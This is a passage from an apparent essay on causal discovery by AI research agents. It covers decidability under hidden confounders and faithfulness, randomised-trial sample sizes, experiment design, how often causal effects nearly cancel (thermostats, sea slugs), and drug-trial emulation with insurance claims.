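The answer changes if the noise is not normal. Genin's *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models* reports that the 2020 paper proved that the direction of an arrow is statistically decidable in LiNGAM, the linear non-normal model described earlier, when there are no hidden confounders. The result does not require faithfulness, but it assumes that an arrow exists and that effect sizes have some upper limit, however large.

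The method gives no answer until the data clearly depart from normality, and how long that will take is unknown. No method can limit the chance of failing to detect an arrow, because a weak enough arrow looks the same in the data as no arrow. If the question includes whether an arrow exists, it is progressively solvable but not decidable.

### What hidden confounders undo

Genin then allowed for hidden confounders and asked whether X is causally upstream of Y, Y is upstream of X, or neither. For linear, non-normal models that satisfy faithfulness and have bounded effect sizes, Genin proved that this question is identifiable and has a pointwise consistent method, but is not statistically decidable. Without faithfulness, it is not even identifiable.

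The proof uses a special property of the normal distribution. If two independent normal variables have the same variance, their sum and difference are also independent. Suppose that each unit of broken sleep raises low mood by one unit, with no confounders, and that the noise in each variable is partly normal. The normal parts could be two separate influences, or the sum and difference of two other influences that affect both sleep and mood.

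Genin uses this ambiguity to build rival models with the causal arrow reversed. In these models, each unit of low mood raises broken sleep by one unit, and two hidden variables affect both. One hidden variable raises broken sleep by 1 through mood and directly reduces it by an amount such as 0.99. As that amount approaches 1 and some of the noise approaches normality, the data become indistinguishable from the original model's, although every rival is faithful and none of its noise is exactly normal. So if a consistent method has settled on the original direction, there is some rival for which it will, with high probability, give the wrong direction.

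Genin also shows that, in this setting, a method can verify with a limited chance of error that the data require a hidden variable. An agent could therefore sometimes report that confounding exists with a guaranteed limit on its chance of error, even when it has no such guarantee for the direction of the effect.

Genin suggests three ways to recover decidability. One is to assume strong faithfulness, which would exclude the near-cancellation. Another is to require a minimum distance from normality, which would exclude the nearly normal noise. The third, which Genin finds more attractive, is to assume that no noise term has a normal component, meaning that none is the sum of a normal variable and something independent of it. Decidability returns under a somewhat stronger version of this assumption, which covers every weighted sum of the noise terms, given faithfulness and upper limits on effect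 sizes and on the number of hidden variables. Noise with a maximum size automatically satisfies the stronger assumption, because a normal component can take arbitrarily large values. Many measured quantities, such as hours of sleep, have natural limits.

Researchers continue to prove new identifiability results. For example, *Linear SCM Identification in the Presence of Confounders and Gaussian Noise* (Sanjaroon and Ramazi, 2025) proves one for models in which only some of the variables are normal. Genin's theorem shows why an agent cannot tell from such a result alone how far to trust an answer from a finite sample.

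### Learning without faithfulness

An analyst can also look for the best achievable standard without assuming faithfulness. If the analyst assumes only the Markov condition, even pointwise consistency is impossible, because two graphs that are not Markov equivalent can produce exactly the same distribution, and any method must fail for one of them. Lin and Zhang (2018), in *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, ask which failures analysts should accept.

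They prove that, for variables with finitely many values, some method meets three conditions together:

- It converges to the true equivalence class almost everywhere, meaning that for each class its failures form a set full of gaps, however closely one looks.
- Wherever it converges, it does so with local uniformity, so that one sample size works for all sufficiently similar distributions from the same class.
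- No other method converges in all the same cases and more.

They also prove that any method meeting the first two conditions converges only when the true graph is minimal. A graph is minimal if no other graph implies all of its independences plus additional ones that hold in the data.

Exact cancellation shows why. Suppose app use affects mood along two paths that cancel, so that a simpler graph with no such effect also fits. If a method converged to the complicated graph here, local uniformity would make it do so for all similar distributions that the complicated graph allows, including every one that the simpler graph can produce. When the simpler graph is true, the method would then be wrong across a region without gaps, which breaks the first condition.

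Minimality is weaker than faithfulness. But if the analyst adds that the distribution is faithful to some graph, which is testable, the methods that meet all three conditions converge exactly when the true graph is faithful. Lin and Zhang conclude that an analyst should proceed as if the assumption were true, because the best achievable performance requires it. Lin develops the philosophical side of this defence in *The Hard Problem of Theory Choice*.

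This improves on the usual argument that exact cancellation has zero probability, which is weak because many other assumptions also fail with zero probability. But it does not address near-cancellation. Local uniformity guarantees that a single sample size works throughout some neighbourhood of the truth, but an analyst who does not know the truth cannot tell what that neighbourhood or sample size is.

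### The objection that today's claim may still be wrong

An agent's user wants to know whether to believe a claim now, and cannot learn this from the fact that the agent will make few retractions later. Rudolf Carnap raised a version of this objection in 1945, against justifying induction by its long-run success. Infinitely many methods converge to the truth, including some that give absurd results for the first million observations.

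Lin (2024) replies in *Convergence to the Truth* that a justified method must meet the highest achievable standard, and that a high enough standard also constrains the short run. Suppose the question is whether all ravens are black, and that any non-black raven would eventually turn up. No method can guarantee the right answer within a known number of observations. But some methods converge to the truth and are also stable, meaning that they never abandon the truth once they return it.

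Stability and convergence are requirements on a method's long-run behavior, but together they rule out concluding "not all ravens are black" after seeing only black ones. A method that drew this conclusion would eventually have to switch to "all ravens are black" if black ravens kept appearing, because it must converge to the truth. If the first white raven appeared after the switch, the method would have held the truth and then abandoned it, which stability forbids.

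The reply succeeds against Carnap but only partly answers the user. It identifies conclusions an agent may not draw yet, such as a direct arrow from noise to mood that no dependence requires. It does not give the probability that a permitted conclusion is true. In the sleep example, an agent with 1,000 observations follows every rule and still reports an effect of 0.5 where there is none. A clinic that acted on the report would treat people's sleep without benefit.

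Kelly and Mayo-Wilson answer that reliability is impossible here without background assumptions stronger than faithfulness, which they consider unrealistic. They are right about methods that must eventually give an answer. But a user who has to make one decision, and can leave things as they are, may prefer an agent that declines to answer and so never has to retract anything. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson exclude such an agent because it never finds the truth, but that failure matters more in science than in a clinic.

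Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, also lets supporters of the theory disagree about which standards count as higher. Counting retractions, for instance, ignores how long each error lasts, so one mistake that stands for twenty years counts for less than two that researchers correct within months.

### What an agent would have to record

Under this view, a causal claim is provisional, and others must be able to tell when to reconsider it. The agent would record the sample size with each claim, along with the smallest correlation it could have detected. With CoDaS's 7,497 participants, that correlation is about 0.032 for a single test with 80% power. Four times as many participants would halve it to about 0.016, and any causal arrows that depended on treating a correlation of 0.02 as zero would then need checking.

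The agent would also list the variables it found unconnected, because these produce the reversals in the flipping theorem. If bedroom temperature later turned out to correlate with sleep, the agent would have to reconsider the arrow between sleep and mood, even though its estimate of the correlation between those two had not changed.

It would then rerun the analysis as new data arrived, with the method fixed in advance. Fa and Culjak's two agents reached opposite findings from the same survey, so a reversal that coincides with a change of method may come entirely from the method. Rerunning the analysis on parts of the existing sample is a weaker check. In the sleep example, the reversal would begin to appear only at around 100,000 observations, so an agent that split 7,497 records in half would probably find the same wrong arrow in both halves.

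Finally, the agent would keep a public record of its reversals. Suppose 12 of the 40 causal arrows it had reported in sleep research reversed when the samples grew tenfold. Readers would then have a reason to doubt the 41st, if they assumed it resembled the others.

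## The view that research agents should run experiments

Outside knowledge, stronger assumptions and provisional conclusions are ways of managing without an experiment. If an agent can randomise the suspected cause, or get somebody else to, it needs none of them to measure the effect. Robins and colleagues note briefly in the 2003 paper that uniformly consistent tests of causal effects do exist for randomised experiments.

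### Why a coin toss is enough

Suppose a confounder Z has arrows into both X and Y. If a coin toss decides X, the arrow from Z to X disappears, and so does the arrow from every other cause of X, including causes nobody has thought of. Only an effect of X on Y can then produce an association between them, so for variables with two values

θ = P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0).

The right-hand side is a difference in observed rates. Such differences have uniformly consistent tests, and therefore so does θ.

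The proof of Theorem 1 used two invented populations to mislead an agent about late app use and low mood. This is what would happen in each if a coin toss decided who used apps at night:

| Population | Low mood when people choose (users, others) | Low mood when a coin decides (users, others) | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden types fix both app use and mood | 40%, 20% | 30%, 30% | None |
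| Resilient people mostly use apps, vulnerable people mostly don't | 50%, 50% | 68%, 39% | 29 points |

The argument does not assume faithfulness, so it holds even when the cancellation is exact. In the smoking example with c = −0.79, assigning cigarettes at random, with the same spread as before, would raise the correlation with disease from 0.009 to about 0.51. An 80% chance of detecting it would then require about 30 people instead of 97,000.

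### How many people a trial needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works whatever the truth is. If n independent outcomes are each 0 or 1, the observed rate misses the true rate by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nt²). To estimate θ to within 0.05 with 95% probability:

1. Keep the rate in each arm of the trial within 0.025 of its true value. The difference between the arms is then within 0.05.
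2. Allow each arm a 2.5% chance of missing, which makes 5% at most for the two together.
3. Solve 2 exp(−2n × 0.025²) = 0.025. This gives n = ln(80) / 0.00125, or 3,506 people in each arm.

The calculation doesn't use the confounders or the causal graph. The agent can fix the sample size in advance and conclude that there is an effect whenever the observed difference exceeds 0.05. If there is no effect, the agent will be wrong at most 5% of the time, and it will miss an effect of 0.10 or more at most 5% of the time.

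The two arms total 7,012 people, slightly fewer than the 7,497 whose records CoDaS searched. A randomised trial of that size could have estimated the effect of late app use on a yes-or-no measure of depression to within five percentage points.

The calculation is also cautious, since applying the inequality directly to the difference between the arms reduces the requirement to 1,476 people per arm, and the usual normal approximation reduces it to about 770. But getting within 0.01 instead of 0.05 takes about 36,900 people per arm by the direct method.

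### How many experiments recover a whole graph

An agent may be trying to learn the whole causal graph, not just one effect. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, proved that N − 1 experiments are enough when there are more than two variables and each experiment randomises at most one of them. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results does not reduce the number needed in the worst case.

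Randomising several variables at once, each with its own coin toss, can take far fewer experiments than randomising them one at a time. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012) considers what an experiment can reveal about a pair of variables. An experiment that sets one of the two shows whether that one directly affects the other. An experiment that sets neither shows whether there is an arrow between them, but not necessarily its direction. An experiment that sets both shows nothing about that pair.

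For street noise, evening coffee, broken sleep and low mood, three rounds are enough, and the last is ordinary observation:

| Pair | Set noise and coffee | Set noise and sleep | Set nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, coffee | Nothing | Noise → coffee? | Any arrow? |
| Noise, sleep | Noise → sleep? | Nothing | Any arrow? |
| Noise, mood | Noise → mood? | Noise → mood? | Any arrow? |
| Coffee, sleep | Coffee → sleep? | Sleep → coffee? | Any arrow? |
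| Coffee, mood | Coffee → mood? | Any arrow? | Any arrow? |
| Sleep, mood | Any arrow? | Sleep → mood? | Any arrow? |

The observational round is necessary because both experiments set the noise variable, so neither could reveal an arrow pointing to it. In general, log₂(N) + 1 rounds, rounded down, are enough for N variables, and the worst case requires that many. With 64 variables, an agent would need 63 experiments if it could set one variable at a time, 19 if it could set eight, and 7 if it could set any number.

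These results assume no hidden common causes, selection bias or feedback. They also assume faithfulness and exact knowledge of the independences in each experiment. Eberhardt and colleagues call their bounds "combinatorial rather than statistical" because the bounds apply to the number of experiments, not the number of people in each one.

Part of the 2003 problem therefore returns. Randomising a variable gives a uniform guarantee about its total effect, but drawing a causal graph also requires separating direct effects from indirect ones. In the earlier example, late app use directly raises mood by 0.3 but lowers it by 0.3 through lost sleep. A trial that randomised app use alone would correctly find a total effect of zero, but an agent would be wrong to then delete the arrow from app use to mood. Randomising app use and sleep together would reveal the direct effect.

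Hidden confounders make the task harder because they can create an association between two variables that nobody has set, even when neither affects the other. Each pair then needs two experiments, one that sets the first variable but not the second and one that does the reverse. Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents*, proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for learning which measured variables affect which, directly or indirectly. One way to meet it is to give each variable a different binary code. For each digit, one experiment sets the variables that have a 1 there and another sets those that have a 0. Sixty-four variables need six-digit codes, so 12 experiments are enough.

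Recovering the full graph, including the hidden causes, can take many more experiments. For some graphs, an agent that has to plan all its experiments in advance needs a number proportional to the number of variables. Addanki and colleagues also assume faithfulness and perfect independence tests.

*Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions* (2018) gives guarantees for finite samples, but only when the graph is already known, including the position of any hidden variables. An algorithm can then use a number of interventions proportional to log n to decide whether two causal models of n variables agree. The constant can be very large, because the lower bound on the number of interventions grows exponentially with the product of the maximum number of direct causes per variable and the size of the largest group of variables linked by hidden confounders.

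### Choosing the next experiment

Worst-case counts of the experiments needed are pessimistic for an agent that already has observational data. The data narrow the possibilities to an equivalence class of causal graphs that fit equally well, and a well-chosen intervention may identify the correct one. Suppose app use and mood are correlated but become independent given sleep, and there are no hidden variables. Three graphs fit: app use → sleep → mood, the reversed chain, and the fork in which sleep affects both.

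The agent could set app use, which would change both sleep and mood under the first graph but neither under the other two. If the three graphs were equally likely beforehand, an average of 1.67 would remain possible after this experiment. Setting sleep instead would change only mood under the first graph, only app use under the second, and both under the third, so one experiment on sleep would identify the graph.

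*Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) applies this rule to models with feedback loops, choosing each intervention by how many possible graphs it is expected to leave. Bayesian methods instead choose the experiment with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the graph. This takes a lot of computation, and the largest evaluation of one such method, CBED, used a network of only 20 variables, according to *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026). ACE instead trains a language model to choose the experiment, given a text description of the graph, the prediction errors for each variable and the recent interventions.

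If each experiment takes six months, an agent may do better to run a batch in parallel than to plan one experiment at a time, even if some turn out to be redundant. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) reviews both approaches, along with designs that limit how many variables an experiment may set.

All of these rules depend on the list of candidate graphs. If an agent has wrongly ruled out hidden confounders, the experiment that best separates its candidates may be a poor test of the true explanation.

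### Adding observational data to a small trial

Trials are often small and observational datasets large, so an agent might try to combine them. Suppose a trial has 250 people in each arm, an observational study has 50,000 app users and 50,000 non-users, and about half the people in each study have low mood. Chance alone typically puts the trial's estimate off by about 0.045 and the observational estimate by about 0.003. But confounding also biases the observational estimate by an unknown amount.

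The observational data are far more accurate than the trial if their bias is 0.01, but useless if it is 0.2. *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (Chen, Zhang and Ye, 2021) proves that the best strategy is close to pooling the data when the bias is below a threshold and using only the trial otherwise. An analyst can do nearly as well without knowing the bias by using the paper's estimator, which compares the two results and relies on the trial alone when they differ by more than chance would explain.

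The trial's 95% confidence interval extends about 0.09 either side of its estimate. A bias of 0.04 in the observational data would usually go undetected in a trial of this size, so a valid interval has to allow for that bias even when the true bias is zero. Chen and colleagues show that, without strong prior knowledge that the bias is small, no interval that is valid for every possible bias can be narrower than the trial's by more than a constant factor. An agent could therefore report a better estimate after adding 100,000 observational records, but it could not justify a much narrower interval.

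### Where randomisation falls short

People in a randomized trial may not do what they are assigned to do. If half of those asked to stop using apps at night keep using them, and the effect of stopping is the same for everyone, a difference of 29 points shrinks to about 14. Detecting half the difference takes roughly four times as many people. Comparing those who stopped with everyone else would bring the confounding back, since depressed people may find it harder to stop. People who drop out before the final questionnaire cause a similar problem.

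An intervention can also change more than its target. Software that blocks social apps at night may also block messages from friends, so a trial of it measures the combined effect. Genetics has a related problem, because suppressing a gene is not the same as randomising how active it is. *DODO* (2025) describes methods that allow for imperfect interventions and for interventions with unknown targets. These methods have to infer from the data what the intervention did, so they depend more on assumptions than a simple comparison of two trial arms does.

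Randomising a variable also hides its usual causes. A trial that randomly assigns app use cannot show whether low mood makes people use their phones more, because the assignment determines their app use regardless of mood.

A correct trial result may not apply to other people. In the population of resilient and vulnerable people, three-quarters are vulnerable and the effect is 29 points. If only half of a trial's volunteers were vulnerable, the trial would find about 19 points. An analyst could correct this by reweighting the results, but only if the trial recorded who was vulnerable. Chen and colleagues state that, in general, researchers must have measured every trait that both changes the size of the effect and differs between the trial and the target population. An unmeasured variable can therefore still mislead an agent after randomisation, although it can no longer make an effect appear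 where none exists.

The guarantee also covers only one planned comparison at a time. An agent that tested 100 useless treatments at the 5% level would get about five false positives on average, and if it reported only those, every effect in its report would be false.

Finally, many experiments are impossible or unethical. Nobody can assign people an age or a childhood, and no ethics board would let an agent assign people to smoke for twenty years. Addanki and colleagues account for some variables being harder to set than others by giving each variable a cost. Their algorithm sets high-cost variables as rarely as possible and finds a set of experiments whose total cost is at most twice the minimum. But if hidden confounders are possible, a complete answer still requires setting every variable at least once, so some questions stay open if even one variable can't be set.

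### More hypotheses than tests

The practical case for experiments is that AI is producing hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists. About 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

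The survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. It also did not assess the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, as Codreanu acknowledges in an interview with Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. If those hypotheses are weak, selecting better ones would help more than building new laboratories.

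This affects some fields more than others. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a computer can check a mathematical proof at almost no cost, whereas biomedical tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. Laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, Zitnik adds, but evidence for the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal.

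If agents propose causal claims faster than anyone can run trials, most of those claims will remain untested for some time. Agents will still need a policy for reporting them, which the recommendation to run experiments doesn't provide.

### The laboratories agents can use

Some agents can already operate laboratory equipment. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* describes a common format that lets an agent control microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used it to run dose-response experiments about three times faster than before, with an agent coordinating the machines. These experiments are interventions in the strict sense, because the machine sets the dose. The agent should still randomise which sample gets which dose, in case samples at the edge of a plate dry out faster.

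The agents still need supervision. When protein samples foamed at the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to guide Anthropic's model Claude to recognise that the problem was a physical failure, not a software bug. The standard also does not yet work with devices that lack a programming interface.

Anthropic has built its own laboratory for physical biology experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, its head of life sciences confirmed in Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). But agents can still automate only a narrow range of experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who builds automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that this range is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder.

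Software, including AI models, is easier to experiment on because an agent can rerun a program with one thing changed. The question about late app use falls in between. An agent could write software to block social apps for randomly chosen volunteers and could analyse the results, but about 7,000 people would have to agree to take part, leave the block on and fill in the questionnaire.

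## How often causes nearly cancel out

The more often causes nearly cancel out, the less an agent that cannot run a trial can trust a discovery algorithm. The 2003 theorem describes a worst case that is remote if strong causes rarely leave weak correlations, but that arises in ordinary data if they often do.

### The volume near a cancellation

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, measured what proportion of possible causal strengths lies close to a violation of faithfulness. They studied linear models with normal noise of variance 1, in which each arrow has a weight between −1 and 1. For a graph with three arrows, the possible combinations of weights form a cube, and those that violate faithfulness form surfaces inside it. Exact violations have zero probability because a surface has no volume. Strong faithfulness also excludes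 a layer on either side of each surface, and weights have a positive probability of falling in these layers because they have volume.

Even a graph with three variables and three arrows has six such surfaces. Suppose late app use breaks sleep with weight 0.56 and lowers mood with weight 0.7, and broken sleep lowers mood with weight 0.8. All three effects are large, and none opposes another. Yet app use and broken sleep are independent among people with the same mood, because holding mood fixed creates a negative association between its two causes. Since 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, that association exactly offsets the effect of app use on sleep. The PC algorithm would therefore delete the arrow from app use to sleep. An agent that knew the time order, and knew that nothing else confounded the three variables, would not need the test that causes this mistake.

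To find out how much space the layers fill in larger graphs, Uhler and colleagues generated 10,000 random graphs for each setting, drawing every weight uniformly from −1 to 1. They calculated all the partial correlations and counted a graph as violating strong faithfulness if at least one that should be non-zero was smaller than λ. For sparse graphs, with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, the share of violations was nearly 1 with λ at 0.1, about 0.9 at 0.01 and about 0.7 at 0.001. For a single test on a sample the size of CoDaS's, λ is about 0.037. If real weights followed this distribution, at least roughly nine in ten of these sparse graphs would contain a dependence too weak for that sample to detect reliably.

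### Weak arrows and offsetting paths

Not all of these violations involve cancellation. In a tree, only one path connects any two variables, so nothing can cancel. Uhler and colleagues nevertheless proved that for a tree with p variables, the share violating strong faithfulness is at least

1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1).

A tree with p variables has p − 1 arrows. If each arrow's weight is drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1, it lies within λ of zero with probability λ, and an arrow that weak leaves some partial correlation below λ. The probability that a tree has such a correlation is therefore at least 0.61 for ten variables with λ at 0.1, and at least 0.39 for fifty variables with λ at 0.01. Ordinary regression also has difficulty detecting small coefficients, and missing an effect of 0.01 usually matters little.

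Graphs with more paths do much worse. The bounds for three arrangements of ten variables are:

| Arrangement | Arrows | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 9 | 61% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Single ring, with no causal loop | 10 | 99% | 37% | 4.5% |
| One cause, eight intermediate variables, one outcome | 16 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 64% |

In the last arrangement, weak arrows alone would account for less than 2% of cases at a λ of 0.001. Most of the 64% comes from paths that offset each other when the analyst holds the outcome and some of the intermediate variables fixed. The number of ways this can happen more than doubles with each added variable.

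Long paths inflate the shares for another reason. Correlation shrinks at every step along a path, so in a straight chain of ten variables, the correlation between the first and the last is below 0.01 at least 95% of the time. PC rarely depends on such distant pairs, so Uhler and colleagues repeated the count for pairs joined by an arrow, holding fixed only as many variables as PC might need to. The shares for ten-variable graphs fell only slightly, so distant pairs do not explain the result.

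They also tried excluding weak effects by requiring every weight to be at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This helped considerably in trees. If every weight is at least 0.5, a path of two arrows contributes at least 0.25, and a tree has no other path to offset it. In dense graphs it made almost no difference, because several strong paths can still add up to nearly zero. A researcher who cares only about large effects can therefore discount the result for a sparse graph but not for a dense one.

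A graph counts as a violation if just one of its correlations or partial correlations is too small, and a ten-variable graph has thousands of them, so the share of causal claims that are wrong could be much lower than the share of graphs that fail. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (Olko, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) examined both shares for nonlinear models. Among sparse graphs with six variables, about half satisfied strong faithfulness with λ at 0.03, and 20% did at 0.1.

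To measure how near-cancellation affects accuracy, researchers generated 90 datasets from graphs with five variables and scored every possible graph. They used neural networks of the same form as those that produced the data, so the limited sample was the main source of error. With 8,000 observations, the method recovered the correct equivalence class for 35 of the 90 datasets, only one more than with 2,500. On average, it got almost a quarter of the edges wrong. The datasets that needed all 8,000 observations had an estimated λ below 0.05, compared with about 0.2 for those that needed only 20.

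Hidden variables make violations more likely. *An empirical study of one of the simplest causal prediction algorithms* tests a method that looks for a particular pattern of independences among four variables and uses it to predict the effect of an intervention. The method worked well in simulations with few hidden variables, but with many it could predict worse than simple baselines that are not even pointwise consistent.

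### Whether real effects resemble random ones

The shares are calculated by drawing causal strengths uniformly from −1 to 1. Real causal strengths don't follow that distribution, and Uhler and colleagues acknowledge that the shares depend on this choice. All the surfaces meet where every weight is zero, so the shares would be higher if most real effects were small and lower if most were near the extremes. For example, if no weight exceeded 0.25 in magnitude, the bound for a ten-variable tree with λ at 0.01 would rise from 9% to 31%.

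CoDaS's leading candidates correlated with depression at only about 0.25. This suggests that small effects are common in such data, although a correlation does not measure the strength of a causal arrow. But many of the additional violations would involve weak arrows, which matter less than strong causes hidden by cancellation.

Another reply is that instead of strong faithfulness, algorithms can assume k-triangle-faithfulness, which a graph without triangles satisfies automatically. Wang tried to calculate how much less this excludes. For a single triangle, at least 41% of weight combinations violate strong faithfulness when λ is 0.1. Wang's lower bound for violations of k-triangle-faithfulness is 1 − (1 − k/2)⁴, or 19% when k is 0.1. That is too high, because only three correlations in a triangle can violate the assumption, and their probabilities of doing so add up to about 9%. The correction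 strengthens Wang's case that k-triangle-faithfulness is the weaker assumption.

For larger graphs, Wang gives an upper limit on the ratio between the two excluded volumes, but derives it by dividing one upper bound by another, which does not limit the ratio. The simulations are therefore better evidence. Wang generated 10,000 graphs with ten variables and an average of five to nine neighbours each. The largest k that all of them satisfied averaged 1.65 × 10⁻⁷. This criterion is severe, since a single bad graph in 10,000 determines the answer. But a guarantee with such a small k would be useless, because an effect of 0.5 could leave a correlation of 0.00000008, which would take about a quadrillion observations to detect.

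Strong effects were not reliably less prone to violations. In eight-variable graphs with k at 0.1, violations became more frequent as arrow strength rose to about 0.5, and less frequent above that. In denser graphs, violations were spread more evenly across all strengths.

### Systems that cancel effects by design

All these estimates treat cancellation as an accident. A thermostat produces it on purpose. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller of this kind. Let P be the room's temperature relative to its target, D the influence of the weather and O the influence of the heating:

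- P = O + D
- Rate of change of O = −100 × P

A controller increases the heating when the room is too cold and decreases it when the room is too warm. Each unit of heating raises the room's temperature by one unit. Yet over a million time steps, the correlation between heating and room temperature was 0.002. The correlation between heating and weather was −0.999, although the controller senses only the room's temperature.

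An idealised day shows why:

| Time | Heating | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Evening | Average and rising | Slightly too cold |
| Coldest part of the night | Highest | On target |
| Morning | Average and falling | Slightly too warm |
| Warmest part of the afternoon | Lowest | On target |

At an average level of heating, the room is too cold as often as it is too warm, and at the highest and lowest levels it is on target. So the room's average temperature is the same at every level of heating, and heating and room temperature are uncorrelated. An agent that relied on the correlations between the three variables would conclude that the heating depends on the weather and has no effect on the room, even though turning the heating off on a cold night would make the room colder.

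The 2003 theorem assumes faithfulness, which fails here. Neither changing the controller's settings nor collecting a longer record restores the correlation, so a method that relies on these correlations cannot be even pointwise consistent. The feedback between heating and temperature also violates the assumption that causal graphs have no loops.

Adjusting for the weather helps only if it is measured almost completely. Heating and weather together determine the room temperature exactly, but when Kennaway treated a tenth of the variance in the weather as unmeasured, the correlation between room temperature and the sum of heating and measured weather fell from 1 to 0.13.

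Regulation can also confuse experimenters. Kennaway gives the example of a candle placed near a thermostat. The heating switches off, and the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who did not know about the thermostat might look for a way the furnace detects candles.

Living things contain many such regulators. In *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, Andersen (2013) argues that evolution favours balanced effects, so we should not expect exact cancellation to be rare just because the parameter values that produce it have zero volume. Rational numbers also take up zero length on the number line, but people use them constantly because people do not pick numbers at random.

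Andersen's main example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the salinity of the water changes with the tides. The slugs can seal themselves off from the water, and two kinds of ion pump in their muscle cells keep their internal balance steady. In the slugs' normal range of conditions, internal salinity is independent of external salinity, even though external salinity affects it through several mechanisms. Slugs with poorly matched mechanisms would have been more likely to die before reproducing.

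Causes that nearly cancel out can still mislead an agent. If the remaining effect is smaller than the measurement error, the variables look independent. They also look independent if the system corrects a disturbance within 50 milliseconds but the instrument records only every 500 milliseconds.

Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, show that ordinary physical constraints can have the same result. If somebody widens a bathtub's drain while the tap is running, water flows out faster at first, but the water level then falls until the outflow again equals the inflow. Once the tub has settled, the drain's size is unrelated to the rate of outflow. In their model of a chain of signalling proteins, a lasting change in the stimulus alters the final protein but leaves the intermediate ones at their original levels.

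Researchers often test discovery algorithms on a dataset about these proteins, and treat a diagram based on biologists' consensus as the correct answer. Blom and Mooij suggest that this kind of adaptation could explain why some algorithms disagree with the diagram. They do not claim that their model is realistic, and they consider the data too limited for strong conclusions about how the proteins affect each other.

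### The philosophical reply

Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, answers that these cancellations seem to violate faithfulness only because the graph leaves something out. Running warms the body but also causes sweating, which cools it. The two effects roughly cancel. If evolution matched them, animals in which they did not match tended to die. Scientists who study living animals are therefore selecting on survival, a collider. In a population that included the animals that died, running and body temperature would be correlated.

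Weinberger treats deliberate balancing in a similar way. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Steel, a city improves its roads, which encourages speeding, and hires just enough police to keep traffic deaths constant. The city's decision depends on how strongly roads and speeding affect deaths, so whatever determines those effects also influences speeding through the number of police. The graph must include this common cause. Once it also includes the city's decision, faithfulness holds as long as the city could have chosen a different number of police.

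Weinberger's argument defends faithfulness as a principle without claiming that it never fails, but it gives little help to an agent whose data come only from survivors, or from one city that made one decision. Steel's own defence is more useful in practice. He points out that an attempt to balance two effects succeeds only if other factors do not keep disturbing the balance. If a city misjudges how many police it needs, roads and deaths will still be correlated. Whether an agent can detect that correlation depends on how large the misjudgement is and how many cities are in the data.

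### What data would settle the matter

*High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) states that violations due to limited samples "can be quite common", citing Uhler and colleagues among others. But the figures from Uhler, Olko and Wang describe randomly generated models, and the sea slug and thermostat examples are individual cases, so none of them gives a rate for real data.

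To estimate how often causes nearly cancel out, researchers would need many pairs of variables for which an experiment has measured the effect and observational records exist for the same population. They could then count how many of the pairs with a substantial effect, say 0.2 or more in standardised units, have an observational correlation within 0.05 of zero. With 10,000 records per pair, chance would typically shift each correlation by only about 0.01. If the true share were 5%, 400 pairs with a substantial effect would be enough to estimate it to within about two percentage points. Discovery algorithms also rely on partial correlations, so the records would have to include other variables from the same system.

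Which pairs of causes and outcomes researchers test matters more than how many they test. They usually run trials on suspected causes that already correlate with the outcome, which excludes causes whose effects nearly cancel out. If nobody tested a pair unless its correlation exceeded 0.05, the estimated rate of near-cancellation would be zero regardless of the true rate. Experiments that set every variable in a system in turn, as some genetic screens do, avoid this bias. Researchers would also have to report results separately for regulated systems, such as thermostats and bathtubs, and unregulated ones, because an average across both would not describe either kind.

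## How well observational studies agree with experiments

Researchers have collected hundreds of pairs of experimental and observational results for the same effect, mostly for medicines. They did this to learn how close a careful observational study usually comes to the result of an experiment, not to count near-cancellations. If it usually comes close, an agent might reasonably rely on observational data even without a worst-case guarantee.

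### Imitating drug trials with insurance claims

RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration, tried to reproduce the results of 32 drug trials using insurance claims, the records of diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions that insurers keep. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes the method. For each trial, the team searched three American databases for patients who met the trial's entry criteria and had just started one of the drugs being compared. They matched patients who had similar estimated probabilities of receiving the drug, based on more than 100 characteristics. They publicly registered each plan before comparing any outcomes.

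Matching brought the estimate from insurance claims data much closer to the trial result. In the LEADER trial, people taking a diabetes drug had cardiovascular events at 0.87 times the rate of people taking a placebo. The claims data gave a ratio of 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after.

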